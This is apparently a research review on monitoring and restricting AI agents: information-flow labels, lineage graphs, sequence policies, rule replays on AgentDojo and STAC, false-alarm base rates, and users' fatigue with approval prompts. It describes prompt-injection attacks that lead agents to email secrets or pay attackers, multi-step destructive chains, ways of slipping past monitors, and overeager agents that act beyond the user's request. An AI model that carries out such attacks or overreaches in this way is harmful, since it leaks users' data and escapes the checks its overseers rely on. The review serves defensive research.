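Suppose only the user may read the secrets file. After the agent opens it, everything the model writes has the same restriction. The email to the outside address therefore breaks the policy on readers, even if the agent has summarised the secrets first. If the agent was following a comment planted in an untrusted file, the email also breaks the policy on trust. An overeager agent that sends the email without having read anything untrusted breaks only the policy on readers. The policy on readers would not be enough by itself, since planted instructions could still make the agent delete a database without sending any data.

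With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, but its restrictions spread too far. After the agent reads the secrets file, it can't even tell a colleague that the application works again, because that message inherits the file's restriction.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the model. If a result would add a restriction to the conversation, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also ask a second, isolated model a question and limit the answer to a fixed format. The isolated model has no tools. For example, it could report whether the database password is missing from the file. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so a policy may let the agent act on it. With the policies in force, FIDES completed on average 8% more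 tasks than a basic agent under label tracking when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1.

FIDES follows data that the agent copies or transforms, but not information revealed by the agent's choices. An agent that reads a secret and then sends one of two harmless messages depending on the secret leaks one bit. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it entirely would block almost any outside call after the agent reads a secret. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a system that tracks such choices. Its model writes a plan as a program. When the program branches on private data, the system also labels every instruction until the branches meet again.

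### Carrying over only the relevant labels

In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the unnecessary restrictions in a different way. Before the model writes its next call, a screener selects the parts of the conversation the call depends on. RTBAS joins only those parts' labels and blanks out everything with a label stricter than the joined one. The model writes the call from what remains. If the joined label breaks the tool's policy, RTBAS asks the user instead of refusing.

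When the agent is about to tell a client that the website is back up, the screener should find that the message doesn't depend on the secrets file. RTBAS then hides the file, the model writes the message without it, and no prompt appears. When the agent is about to send the secrets, the file is relevant, so its label stays and the user gets a prompt. If the screener wrongly leaves the file out, the task fails, but the model can't leak the secrets because it no longer sees the file.

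Zhong and colleagues built two screeners, one that asks a language model which parts matter and one that uses a small network trained on attention scores, a measure of how strongly each part of the text influenced the output. They tested both on 37 tasks with private data, involving payments, flights and shopping:

| Method | Needless prompts | Missing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 29.7% | 0% |
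| Hide all private data and never ask | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS with a language model as screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 16.2% | 10.8% |

There were so few tasks that the best screener's figures correspond to three needless prompts and four missing ones. A prompt counts as missing here when the user should have had the chance to share private data, such as a card number needed to book a flight.

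RTBAS also blocked every AgentDojo attack that broke its policies. But one attack succeeded because the researchers had labelled the content containing the malicious text as trusted, so the protection depends on accurate labels. In the Slack tasks, where agents often read an untrusted website and then act on it, the task success rate without attacks fell to 33% with one screener and 22% with the other. The test skipped every suspicious call, so more tasks would probably have succeeded if a user could have approved some of those calls.

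The language-model screener also raised the average time for a banking task from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds, and the cost from about 1.5 to 3.2 cents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, names delay as a main obstacle to label tracking in agents that have to respond quickly.

### Lineage graphs

The host can keep a graph of how the agent made each file to track which file contains what, since labels on a conversation don't show this. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this for an approval interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. For every call, a trusted recorder stores the operation, its actual arguments, the files and other resources involved, and the observed effects, without ever relying on the agent's own account. Links in the graph mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to".

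If the agent writes a file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the ancestors of the new file include all the ancestors of its inputs:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The monitor keeps every input's ancestry, so it doesn't need to determine whether the agent copied anything from a given input.

Before a call, the monitor works out the combined effect of the call and its history and compares it with the user's restrictions. It returns one of three verdicts:

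- **Unknown:** the record is incomplete for this call.
- **Violation:** the effect breaks one of the restrictions.
- **Allowed:** neither of these applies.

Suppose the agent packs the secrets into an archive called "diagnostics.zip" and attaches it to the outside email. The graph links the attachment to the secrets file, so a monitor that restricts that file returns a violation. If the agent attaches only the error log, the monitor can allow the email even though the agent opened the secrets earlier. If an unmonitored program had created the archive, the verdict would be unknown.

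Lineage is less helpful for text that the model writes itself, because a recorder outside the model can't detect which inputs the model used when it wrote, for example, the body of an email. If the host counts everything the model has read as an ancestor of the email, it brings back the false alarm about the message to the client, but if it counts nothing, it misses a password that the model types into the email.

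On Hossain and colleagues' 240 scripted checkpoints, the monitor detected 89.2% of violations, and 95.5% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Precision would be lower in everyday use, where violations are much rarer. The monitor missed seven violations outright and returned "unknown" for another six, which count as misses in the 89.2% figure. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no further call to a language model.

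Removing parts of the monitor showed how much each contributes to the detection of cumulative violations:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected |
|---|---|
| Full monitor | 86.2% |
| Without lineage | 60.0% |
| Without the user's restrictions | 37.5% |
| Without accumulated state | 20.0% |

Even without lineage, the rest of the session state was enough to catch more than half of the violations. Without information about the user's restrictions, false alarms also rose from 4% to 12.5%, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for knowing what this user has forbidden.

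The researchers also let the monitor block calls, treating "unknown" as a reason to block. In 120 attacked runs, an agent based on a small Llama model carried out a forbidden action 52 times without the monitor and six times with it. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the monitor, down from 104 without it. When the record of events was incomplete, detection of cumulative violations fell to 63.8%, and the agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking the user about unknown cases and stating what evidence is missing.

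### Listing the permitted sequences

All of these methods need someone to foresee the danger, or at least to label the data. In Sapien, from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a language model instead reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, then writes a policy listing the permitted sequences of calls. The model writes the policy before the agent starts work and sees none of the content the agent will read, so a planted instruction normally cannot influence the policy.

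The policy is a regular expression, a compact notation for sequences, in which "." means "then", "+" means "or" and "*" means "any number of times". For the broken web application, it might be:

```
(read_log + read_file)* . edit_file(path="settings.yaml") . restart_app
```

Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows. Each state is a point in the task, and each arrow is a permitted call. Sapien allows a pending call only if it matches an arrow from a current state. No arrow in this example matches "send_email", so Sapien denies the email containing the secrets, even without a pattern about secrets.

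The arrows can also have conditions that refer to earlier results. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transactions first and then pay only a sender and amount that appear there. For tasks that depend on a document, such as a to-do list, the policy can contain a gap, which Sapien fills once the agent has fetched the document. When Sapien denies a call, it tells the agent why rather than asking the user. In Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of denials within one retry, but in AgentDojo they recovered from only 17 of 54 denials.

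Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

| Test | Attacks ruled out by Sapien | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 93.2–95.2% | 82.7–86.8% |
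| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 64.6% | 32.4% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 62.5–85.0% | 22.5–35.0% |

The gap is wider in Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task requires. In both collections, more than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text. If the user had also asked the agent to email a client after the repair, the policy would permit that email, and a hijacked agent could put the password in it. Sapien can have a language model check the text, but the researchers assumed an attacker could fool this check.

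Under Sapien's restrictions, agents completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did without a policy. The main drawback is the time it takes to write a policy, which was 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, and about 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. The automaton's check took less than a millisecond.

An organisation whose agent does similar work every day could learn the permitted behaviour from past sessions. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) records where each argument of a call came from and compares new calls with earlier legitimate and attacked runs. A classifier allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, Agent-Sentry checks whether recipients, account numbers and similar values appeared in past legitimate runs or come from a trusted source. If doubt remains, a language model compares the call with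 the user's request.

Agent-Sentry's headline figures, 94.3% of successful attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless sessions allowed, come from fitting and testing the system on the same sessions. On new sessions, a simple rule-based version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless sessions. A version with a trained classifier blocked 91.2% and allowed only 69.1%, because the collection contained just 126 harmless sessions to train on. On a much larger collection that the researchers generated, the trained version scored over 96% on both measures. The method therefore seems best suited to an agent with a narrow job and a long record.

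Agent-Sentry could still miss the running example because it looks mainly for values that came from untrusted content. An overeager agent could take the password from a local file and the supplier's address from the user's contacts, both trusted sources. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to record where values came from. It checks that record against the text of earlier results, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still mislead it.

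### Several actions in one shell command

A single shell command can carry out a whole sequence in one call. For example, an agent can read the secrets file, compress it and upload the result in one line. The host then receives one shell call with no earlier source call, so a rule about two separate calls never matches.

The host can split the command line into separate commands before matching it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies this method to 197 recorded shell sessions. Where one command passes its output directly to the next, the method inserts an imaginary file that the first command writes and the second reads. It then assigns each command a rule for carrying labels forward. The line in the example becomes a read, a compression and an upload, which any of the methods for sequences can handle.

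This fails when the command starts a script, because the script's actions aren't in the command line. Tiffany and colleagues had the same problem with tools that run arbitrary Python code. They denied agents Toolathlon's main Python tool altogether and required Sapien's policies to name the permitted shell commands.

Coding agents need the shell, but their hosts may record little of what it does. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a host that always denies certain commands, such as "sudo" and "git push", runs a list of read-only commands without asking, and requires approval for everything else. One of the read-only commands is "cat", which prints a file. The host doesn't track which files a shell command touched, so an agent can print a file of secrets without a prompt, and the host's file records won't show that the agent read it.

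Tracking data below the level of tool calls would fill this gap. *AOHP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents that keeps labels attached to sensitive data as the agent copies, transforms and transfers it. An ordinary host can take a simpler approach and treat the output of any command it can't analyse as if it contained everything the command could read. This will cause false alarms, but cutting off the shell's network access removes the most dangerous sinks, so the host needs to ask the user for confirmation much less often.

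### Subagents

Many agents hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. Suppose the main agent reads the secrets and asks a subagent to send "the following diagnostic text" to the supplier. The subagent's trace begins with that request and contains no source, so a host that matches each agent's trace separately would treat the email as ordinary.

The user's restrictions can disappear in the same way. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), each handover may shorten the original request or lose part of it, and the subagent may then call a tool with credentials that identify the software but not the user.

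*DelegateGuard* (2026) treats a message from one agent to another as a transmission, like an outgoing email. The subagent receives only the labels and sinks that its part of the task requires. Writing to memory shared by several agents also counts as a sink, and an agent that later reads the entry receives its labels. A subagent can't remove a label by declaring the data harmless. Because DelegateGuard does not inspect content, its protection depends on correct labels and sensible initial permissions.

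The host also has to track which agent delegated each task. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes trusted records of every handover, so that a check on the subagent's call can cover the whole chain of handovers that led to it. Merging all the agents' calls into one trace is simpler, but it makes a window of *n* calls even less reliable. If five subagents work in parallel, their calls can push the call that read the secrets file out of the window within seconds.

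### State that outlasts a session

A session's trace ends with the session, but data the agent read may remain. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) lists where information can survive: the agent's memory, files in its workspace, databases and the state of connected applications. For example, on Monday an agent repairs the web application and saves a note that includes the database password. On Thursday, the agent uses its notes to write a progress report for a client. Thursday's trace contains no call that opened the secrets file.

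Planted instructions can survive in the same places. In the *ZoneClaw* (2026) experiments, content that agents saved to memory in one session compromised later, unrelated tasks in more than half of the trials in each of the eight test settings.

FIDES discards its labels when a run ends. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that attaches the label to the memory entry itself, so it is still there in later runs. The system also protects labels cryptographically, because an attacker who can write to the memory could otherwise relabel an entry as trusted. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) provides 400 scenarios for testing this kind of tracking, including some in which data passes between sessions or agents. Content from a source reaches or influences a sink in half of the 400 scenarios.

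The host must then decide how reading a labelled entry affects the session. Under a strict policy in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), reading one untrusted entry makes the whole session untrusted, and the agent can't call any sink for the rest of the session. A proof shows that an attacker who plants instructions by email in one session cannot trigger a sink in another session that retrieves them. But reading the inbox also makes the session untrusted, so an email assistant couldn't reply to a message it had just read.

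Memory entries can also have their own labels instead of sharing one per session. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares these options. If everything saved from a session takes the session's strictest label, no dangerous entry is missed, but a single excerpt from an untrusted web page makes most of the memory unusable. Separate labels keep the memory usable, but the host has to work out which sources each entry came from, and an attacker can write text that makes them harder to identify. AgentKernel uses separate labels and relies on a fixed list of permitted operations, enforced by the operating system, to limit the damage when a label is wrong.

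## How often do the patterns catch attacks, and how often do they interrupt ordinary work?

Testing how often a pattern catches attacks and how often it interrupts ordinary work requires recordings of both. Kekatos and colleagues took theirs from public collections that other researchers had built for testing agents. They ran the recorded tool calls through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against rules in temporal logic, and counted how often the rules fired. A replay like this is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but it can't show what the agent would have done after the host stopped it.

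### The test collections

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each attack test gives the agent a user task and plants instructions for an attacker goal in something the agent will read. A program then inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

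The main results come from runs (recorded sessions) of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs. Only 123 usable runs had no attack.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes attack chains of two to six tool calls. In one example, the agent compresses an important patent document into a ZIP archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then deletes all ZIP files to free disk space, which destroys the only remaining copy. Such chains succeeded in 91% of cases on average against eight language models.

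In STAC, the attacker writes to the agent as the user, for example from a hijacked account. A permission prompt would go to the attacker, so catching a chain helps only if the host refuses the call or alerts someone else. STAC also has no harmless sessions, so it can be used to measure a detection rate but not a false-alarm rate.

### Five generic rules

Kekatos and colleagues wrote one rule for each of their five classes of risky action, such as payments and exports of data. Every rule requires an earlier approval. The rule for destructive actions is

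□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*)).

The symbol □ means "at every point in the session", ∀*a* means "for every action *a*", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". In words, whenever the agent takes a destructive action, someone must already have approved it. MonPoly looks for violations, which have the form

destructive(*a*) ∧ ¬◆ approved(*a*),

a destructive action with no approval before it.

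The replay used a looser version of this rule, in which any earlier call with an approval word such as "confirm" in its name suppressed all later alarms. In one STAC attack chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The rule raises no alarm because of the third call, even though the agent made that call itself.

The five rules flagged the harmful last call in 347 of the 483 STAC chains, or 71.8%. Three other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number, so the result is unlikely to be due to a programming error. In AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 36 of the 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. That last figure is uncertain because there were so few harmless runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 38%.

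The results varied widely between AgentDojo's four settings:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 40.1% | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 60.9% | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 19.9% | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 9.3% | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All four | 28.9% | 70.1% | 29.3% |

In the banking tests, the rules caught almost every attack but also fired in 19 of 24 harmless runs, because a banking assistant routinely pays people and changes payment details. In the travel tests, agents rarely took any action in the five classes, so the rules caught few of the attacks and interrupted few of the harmless runs.

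The rates of caught attacks and interrupted ordinary work rise and fall together because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. A rule that requires prior approval therefore fires on every action of the type it covers. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of risky keywords would have reached the same verdicts. In the patent document example, the rule for destructive actions fires on the ZIP deletion because it is a deletion, whether or not the archive holds the last copy. The rule would also fire if a user cleared out old downloads.

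Sorting the tools more accurately did not help. When the researchers replaced the keyword classes of 54 tools with hand-assigned labels, detection rose to 79.9%, but false alarms rose to 43.9%. GPT-4o's results were not unusual. Across the 22 models with published recordings, detection ranged from 48% to 92% and false alarms from 17% to 35%.

The rules did worse on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm depends on what the text means, as with bad advice or a breach of privacy, and rules about the type and order of calls can't detect that.

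### When the alarm came

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes before the harmful call runs. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the only alarm came at the last harmful call, which is early enough if the host checks each call before running it. In the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired.

The 52.4% figure probably overstates how much warning a user would get. An attacked run also includes the user's own task, and the rules don't distinguish the user's payments and emails from the attacker's, so some early alarms may have been about a harmless call. A user would have good reason to approve such a call, and under the loose version of the rule, that approval would silence every later alarm in the session.

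In STAC, 61.5% of the chains set off an alarm only at the last call and 11.8% set one off earlier. One would expect this because the earlier steps are harmless by design.

### Two payments with the same three calls

To do better than a keyword list, a rule has to use something that differs between attacks and ordinary work. In the two banking runs mentioned earlier, the three calls are the same and only the origin of the payee's account number differs:

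| Call | Harmless run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Returns a supplier's invoice | Returns an email with a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" |
| get_transactions | Returns past payments, including some to the supplier | Returns the same past payments |
| send_money | Pays the supplier's account | Pays an account that appears only in the email |

The generic payment rule fires in both runs. The narrower rule fires only on

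transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(*p*),

a transfer to a payee *p* whom no earlier record lists as a sender or recipient. In the harmless run, the lookup makes the supplier a known payee and the rule stays silent. In the attacked run it fires.

The narrower rule cut false alarms on GPT-4o's banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. These figures are for the payment rule alone, so they differ from the banking figures for all five rules. A similar rule for emails to people outside the user's directory had a smaller effect in the office tests, cutting false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

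The payee rule reduced false alarms for 20 of the 22 models. The median reduction was 8 percentage points, so GPT-4o's drop of 20 points is larger than usual. The rule can't increase false alarms, because it fires only where the generic rule already does.

Users would notice even less improvement, since a run without a payment alarm may still set off another rule. Replacing both generic rules with narrower ones reduced the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm only from 29.0% to 24.2% across the four settings. Detection hardly changed, falling from 69.9% to 69.4%. To reduce interruptions substantially, the owner of a pattern database would have to narrow nearly every entry, not just the noisiest.

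The payee rule was also the one that planted text could fool, until the researchers changed it to accept only account numbers returned by the agent's own lookups. An attacker who controls the bank's lookup tool could still get around the corrected rule.

The original and corrected versions give identical results on recordings without planted records, so a developer who tests only with ordinary sessions and standard attacks would not find out that the original is easy to fool.

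### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the GPT-4o recordings, successful attacks outnumber harmless runs by almost 16 to one. The five rules raised 1,354 true alarms and 36 false ones there, so a user who got an alarm would nearly always be right to reject the call. The proportions reverse in everyday use, where nearly all sessions are harmless.

Suppose one run in 1,000 is a successful attack. Out of 1,000 runs, the rules flag 0.701 of the one attack on average, and 29.3% of the 999 harmless runs, or about 293. That is about 418 false alarms for each true one. In general, if *π* is the share of runs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

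false alarms per true alarm = ((1 − *π*) / *π*) × (*f* / *d*).

The same calculation for the lineage monitor that Hossain and colleagues built, with a detection rate of 89.2% and a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, gives about 47. The table shows how both figures depend on how common attacks are:

| Share of attacks | False alarms per true alarm, five generic rules | False alarms per true alarm, lineage monitor |
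|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 41 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 418 | 47 |

The columns are not directly comparable because Kekatos and colleagues counted whole runs, while Hossain and colleagues counted checkpoints, the moments when the agent is about to take one consequential action. A session can include many checkpoints. If each session has eight, and errors at each checkpoint are independent, a false-alarm rate of 4.2% per checkpoint interrupts 29% of harmless sessions, about the same share as the five generic rules do. Assuming one attack in 1,000 checkpoints is also different from assuming one attack in 1,000 runs.

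The figure of 47 excludes cases where the lineage monitor returned "unknown" because its record was incomplete, which happened at six of the 120 dangerous checkpoints and two of the 120 harmless ones. Prompting the user in those cases too would catch more attacks, but it would raise about 62 needless prompts for each useful one.

The low share of true alarms is an old problem in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) starts with a medical example. A test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick people. The base-rate fallacy is overlooking how rare the condition is when judging such a result.

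Axelsson then considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% while keeping the same false-alarm rate would reduce that share only to 58%. The false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness. Axelsson expected that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

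Again assuming one attack in 1,000, half of the alarms from the five generic rules would be true if the rules fired in only about one in 1,400 harmless runs. None of the collections is large enough to confirm a rate that low. Even no false alarms in all 123 harmless runs would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 2.4%. Confirming a rate of one in 1,400 would take more than 4,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

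Tests of other agent monitors have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations. In those that mixed attacks with harmless samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and nobody had tested how the results changed with a smaller share. In their own experiment, they used a simple statistical model based on the tools an agent had called and features such as session length. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each true one. If one in 1,000 were attacks, it would raise about 249.

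The false-alarm rate also depends on the work that people give the agent. The model in that experiment flagged 12% of the ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of those meant to be hard to distinguish from attacks. A company whose agent pays new suppliers every day should therefore expect more false alarms than the same rules produced in a test. Abbasi and colleagues advise checking a detector on local sessions before relying on its alarms.

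Nobody has a good measurement of how common successful attacks are in real use, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration. If successful attacks are rarer than that, the number of false alarms per true alarm increases in proportion.

### What the recordings lack

Some of the 123 runs without a planted attack were probably not ordinary work. AgentDojo's developers also gave agents the attacker goals directly, as if they were user requests, to test whether the goals were achievable. Abbasi and colleagues found 65 such runs among the harmless AgentDojo recordings of five models. In each of the four settings, the number of replayed runs without a planted attack matches the number of user tasks plus attacker goals, except for one banking run that the researchers excluded because it contained no tool calls. If the replay did include these runs, an alarm during a run whose goal was to "send as much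 money as possible" to a stranger's account counted as a false alarm.

The published counts don't show how many of the 36 false alarms came from such runs, so the rules could have flagged anywhere from about 15% to 34% of the ordinary tasks. Even at 15%, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, the rules would raise more than 200 false alarms for each true one.

The lack of approvals has a larger effect, because the five rules depend on approvals. AgentDojo has none, since its user writes only the opening message. STAC has several user messages per chain, but only six of its 483 chains include an approval, and only three include one before the harmful step. In R-Judge, only two records include an approval.

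Sessions differ greatly when a user can answer. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same search on τ-bench, a collection of 1,980 recorded conversations with airline and retail customer service agents. The agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, and the customer writes about seven messages per session. In 52.5% of the sessions, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so researchers can't use it to measure detection. The most useful new collection would combine its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

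The collections also lack timestamps, so they provide no estimate of how often a rule with a time limit would catch an attack or interrupt someone's work.

The twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose recording for every event would fill these gaps:

| What the fields record | Fields |
|---|---|
| When the event happened, and in which session | Timestamp, session identifier |
| Who did what | Actor, tool, action |
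| What the action affected and who received it | Object, recipient |
| Where the data came from and whether to trust it | Source, trust domain |
| Which approval covers the action | Approval identifier |
| What changed | State before, state after |

Existing collections include the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. A host has most of the other information when it makes a call, so recording it takes little work. But the approval field would stay empty in a test like AgentDojo's, where the user has no chance to approve anything.

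The 29.3% therefore does not predict how the rules would perform on a host that asks its users and remembers their answers. Recorded approvals would prevent some false alarms, since the rules would no longer fire on a payment the user had already confirmed. They could also lower the detection rate if an approval for one payment covered a later one to an attacker. The size of both effects depends on how precisely an approval specifies the payee and the amount, and on whether the user read the prompt before approving.

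## How do people respond when agents keep asking for approval?

Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% when it introduced auto mode and 97% in August 2026. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic infers from this difference that many users click through permission prompts by reflex.

The rise from 93% to 97% does not show that users became less careful. Anthropic did not explain how it calculated either figure, and users who had switched to auto mode by August no longer answered most prompts.

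### What an approval rate can show

Most requests are harmless, and users are usually right to approve those. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99% of them. An approval rate of 97% is therefore what one would expect from both careful and careless users.

The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because users may reject a safe plan when they prefer a different design or forgot to mention a requirement. They have far less to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests.

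An overall approval rate doesn't show whether people distinguish necessary actions from unwanted ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 non-programmers supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people, who had to decide on every action, approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the unwanted ones, or about 73% of all prompts.

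If only one action in 100 had been unwanted, the same people would have approved

0.99 × 94.1% + 0.01 × 40.3% ≈ 93.6%

of all prompts. That is close to Anthropic's first figure, yet these people stopped about 60% of the unwanted actions. To measure attention, researchers need to know which prompts the users should have rejected.

### How users avoid prompts

Users' settings are clearer evidence that the prompts bother them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run any script, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of users could have granted such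 broad permission.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off.

The security vendor UpGuard (2026) found similar permissions among 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. In 14.5% of the files, the agent could run any Python script without asking, in 22.2% it could delete files, and in 21.3% it could use curl, a program that can download and upload data. An agent with permission to use curl could read the secrets file and upload it without a prompt. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding any action. Developers normally keep these files out of public repositories, so the sample may overrepresent careless users.

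The design of the prompts contributes to this. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule, and UpGuard notes that the suggested rule can cover a command with any arguments. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts in commercial products most commonly let the user make an approval last for the session or permanently. Each time a user accepts one of these options, the agent can do more without asking.

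Some users have lost files after switching prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (for example, it showed a command but not its effect on the files). The reports can't show how much riskier working without prompts is, because they don't include the people who did so and lost nothing.

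Users can also have reasons other than fatigue to switch prompts off. In Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share grew with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder describes that increase as small. Some of these users may have deliberately switched from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. Monitoring lets them stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong module, but not recall an email it has already sent.

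### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic measured attention more directly in an experiment it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

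Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A host that stopped a command whenever either the testers or auto mode objected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. But these testers had to answer every prompt. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that an automated reviewer was unsure about.

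The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the overall failure. If the testers had kept up their early rejection rate, they would still have approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may have already developed a habit of approving in earlier work with agents, or they may not have understood the commands.

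The drop could also have other causes. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people before and after they tired. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start or had longer tasks. The later prompts may have been more complicated, which would make an odd command harder to notice. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Random timing would rule out some of these explanations.

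It's also uncertain how well the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. So users who have something to lose also let damaging actions through, although some of these actions may have run without a prompt because of standing permissions. The comparison between modes is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

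Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it published to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The experiment compared people and auto mode only on dangerous commands, so it provides no false-alarm rate to compare with the 89%. The averages also hide differences between people. In its earlier post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action.

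Willison accepted the main conclusion that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A software package includes instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks like normal setup, but it starts a second package that steals data. A person who read the confirmation prompt carefully would also have little reason to refuse the command.

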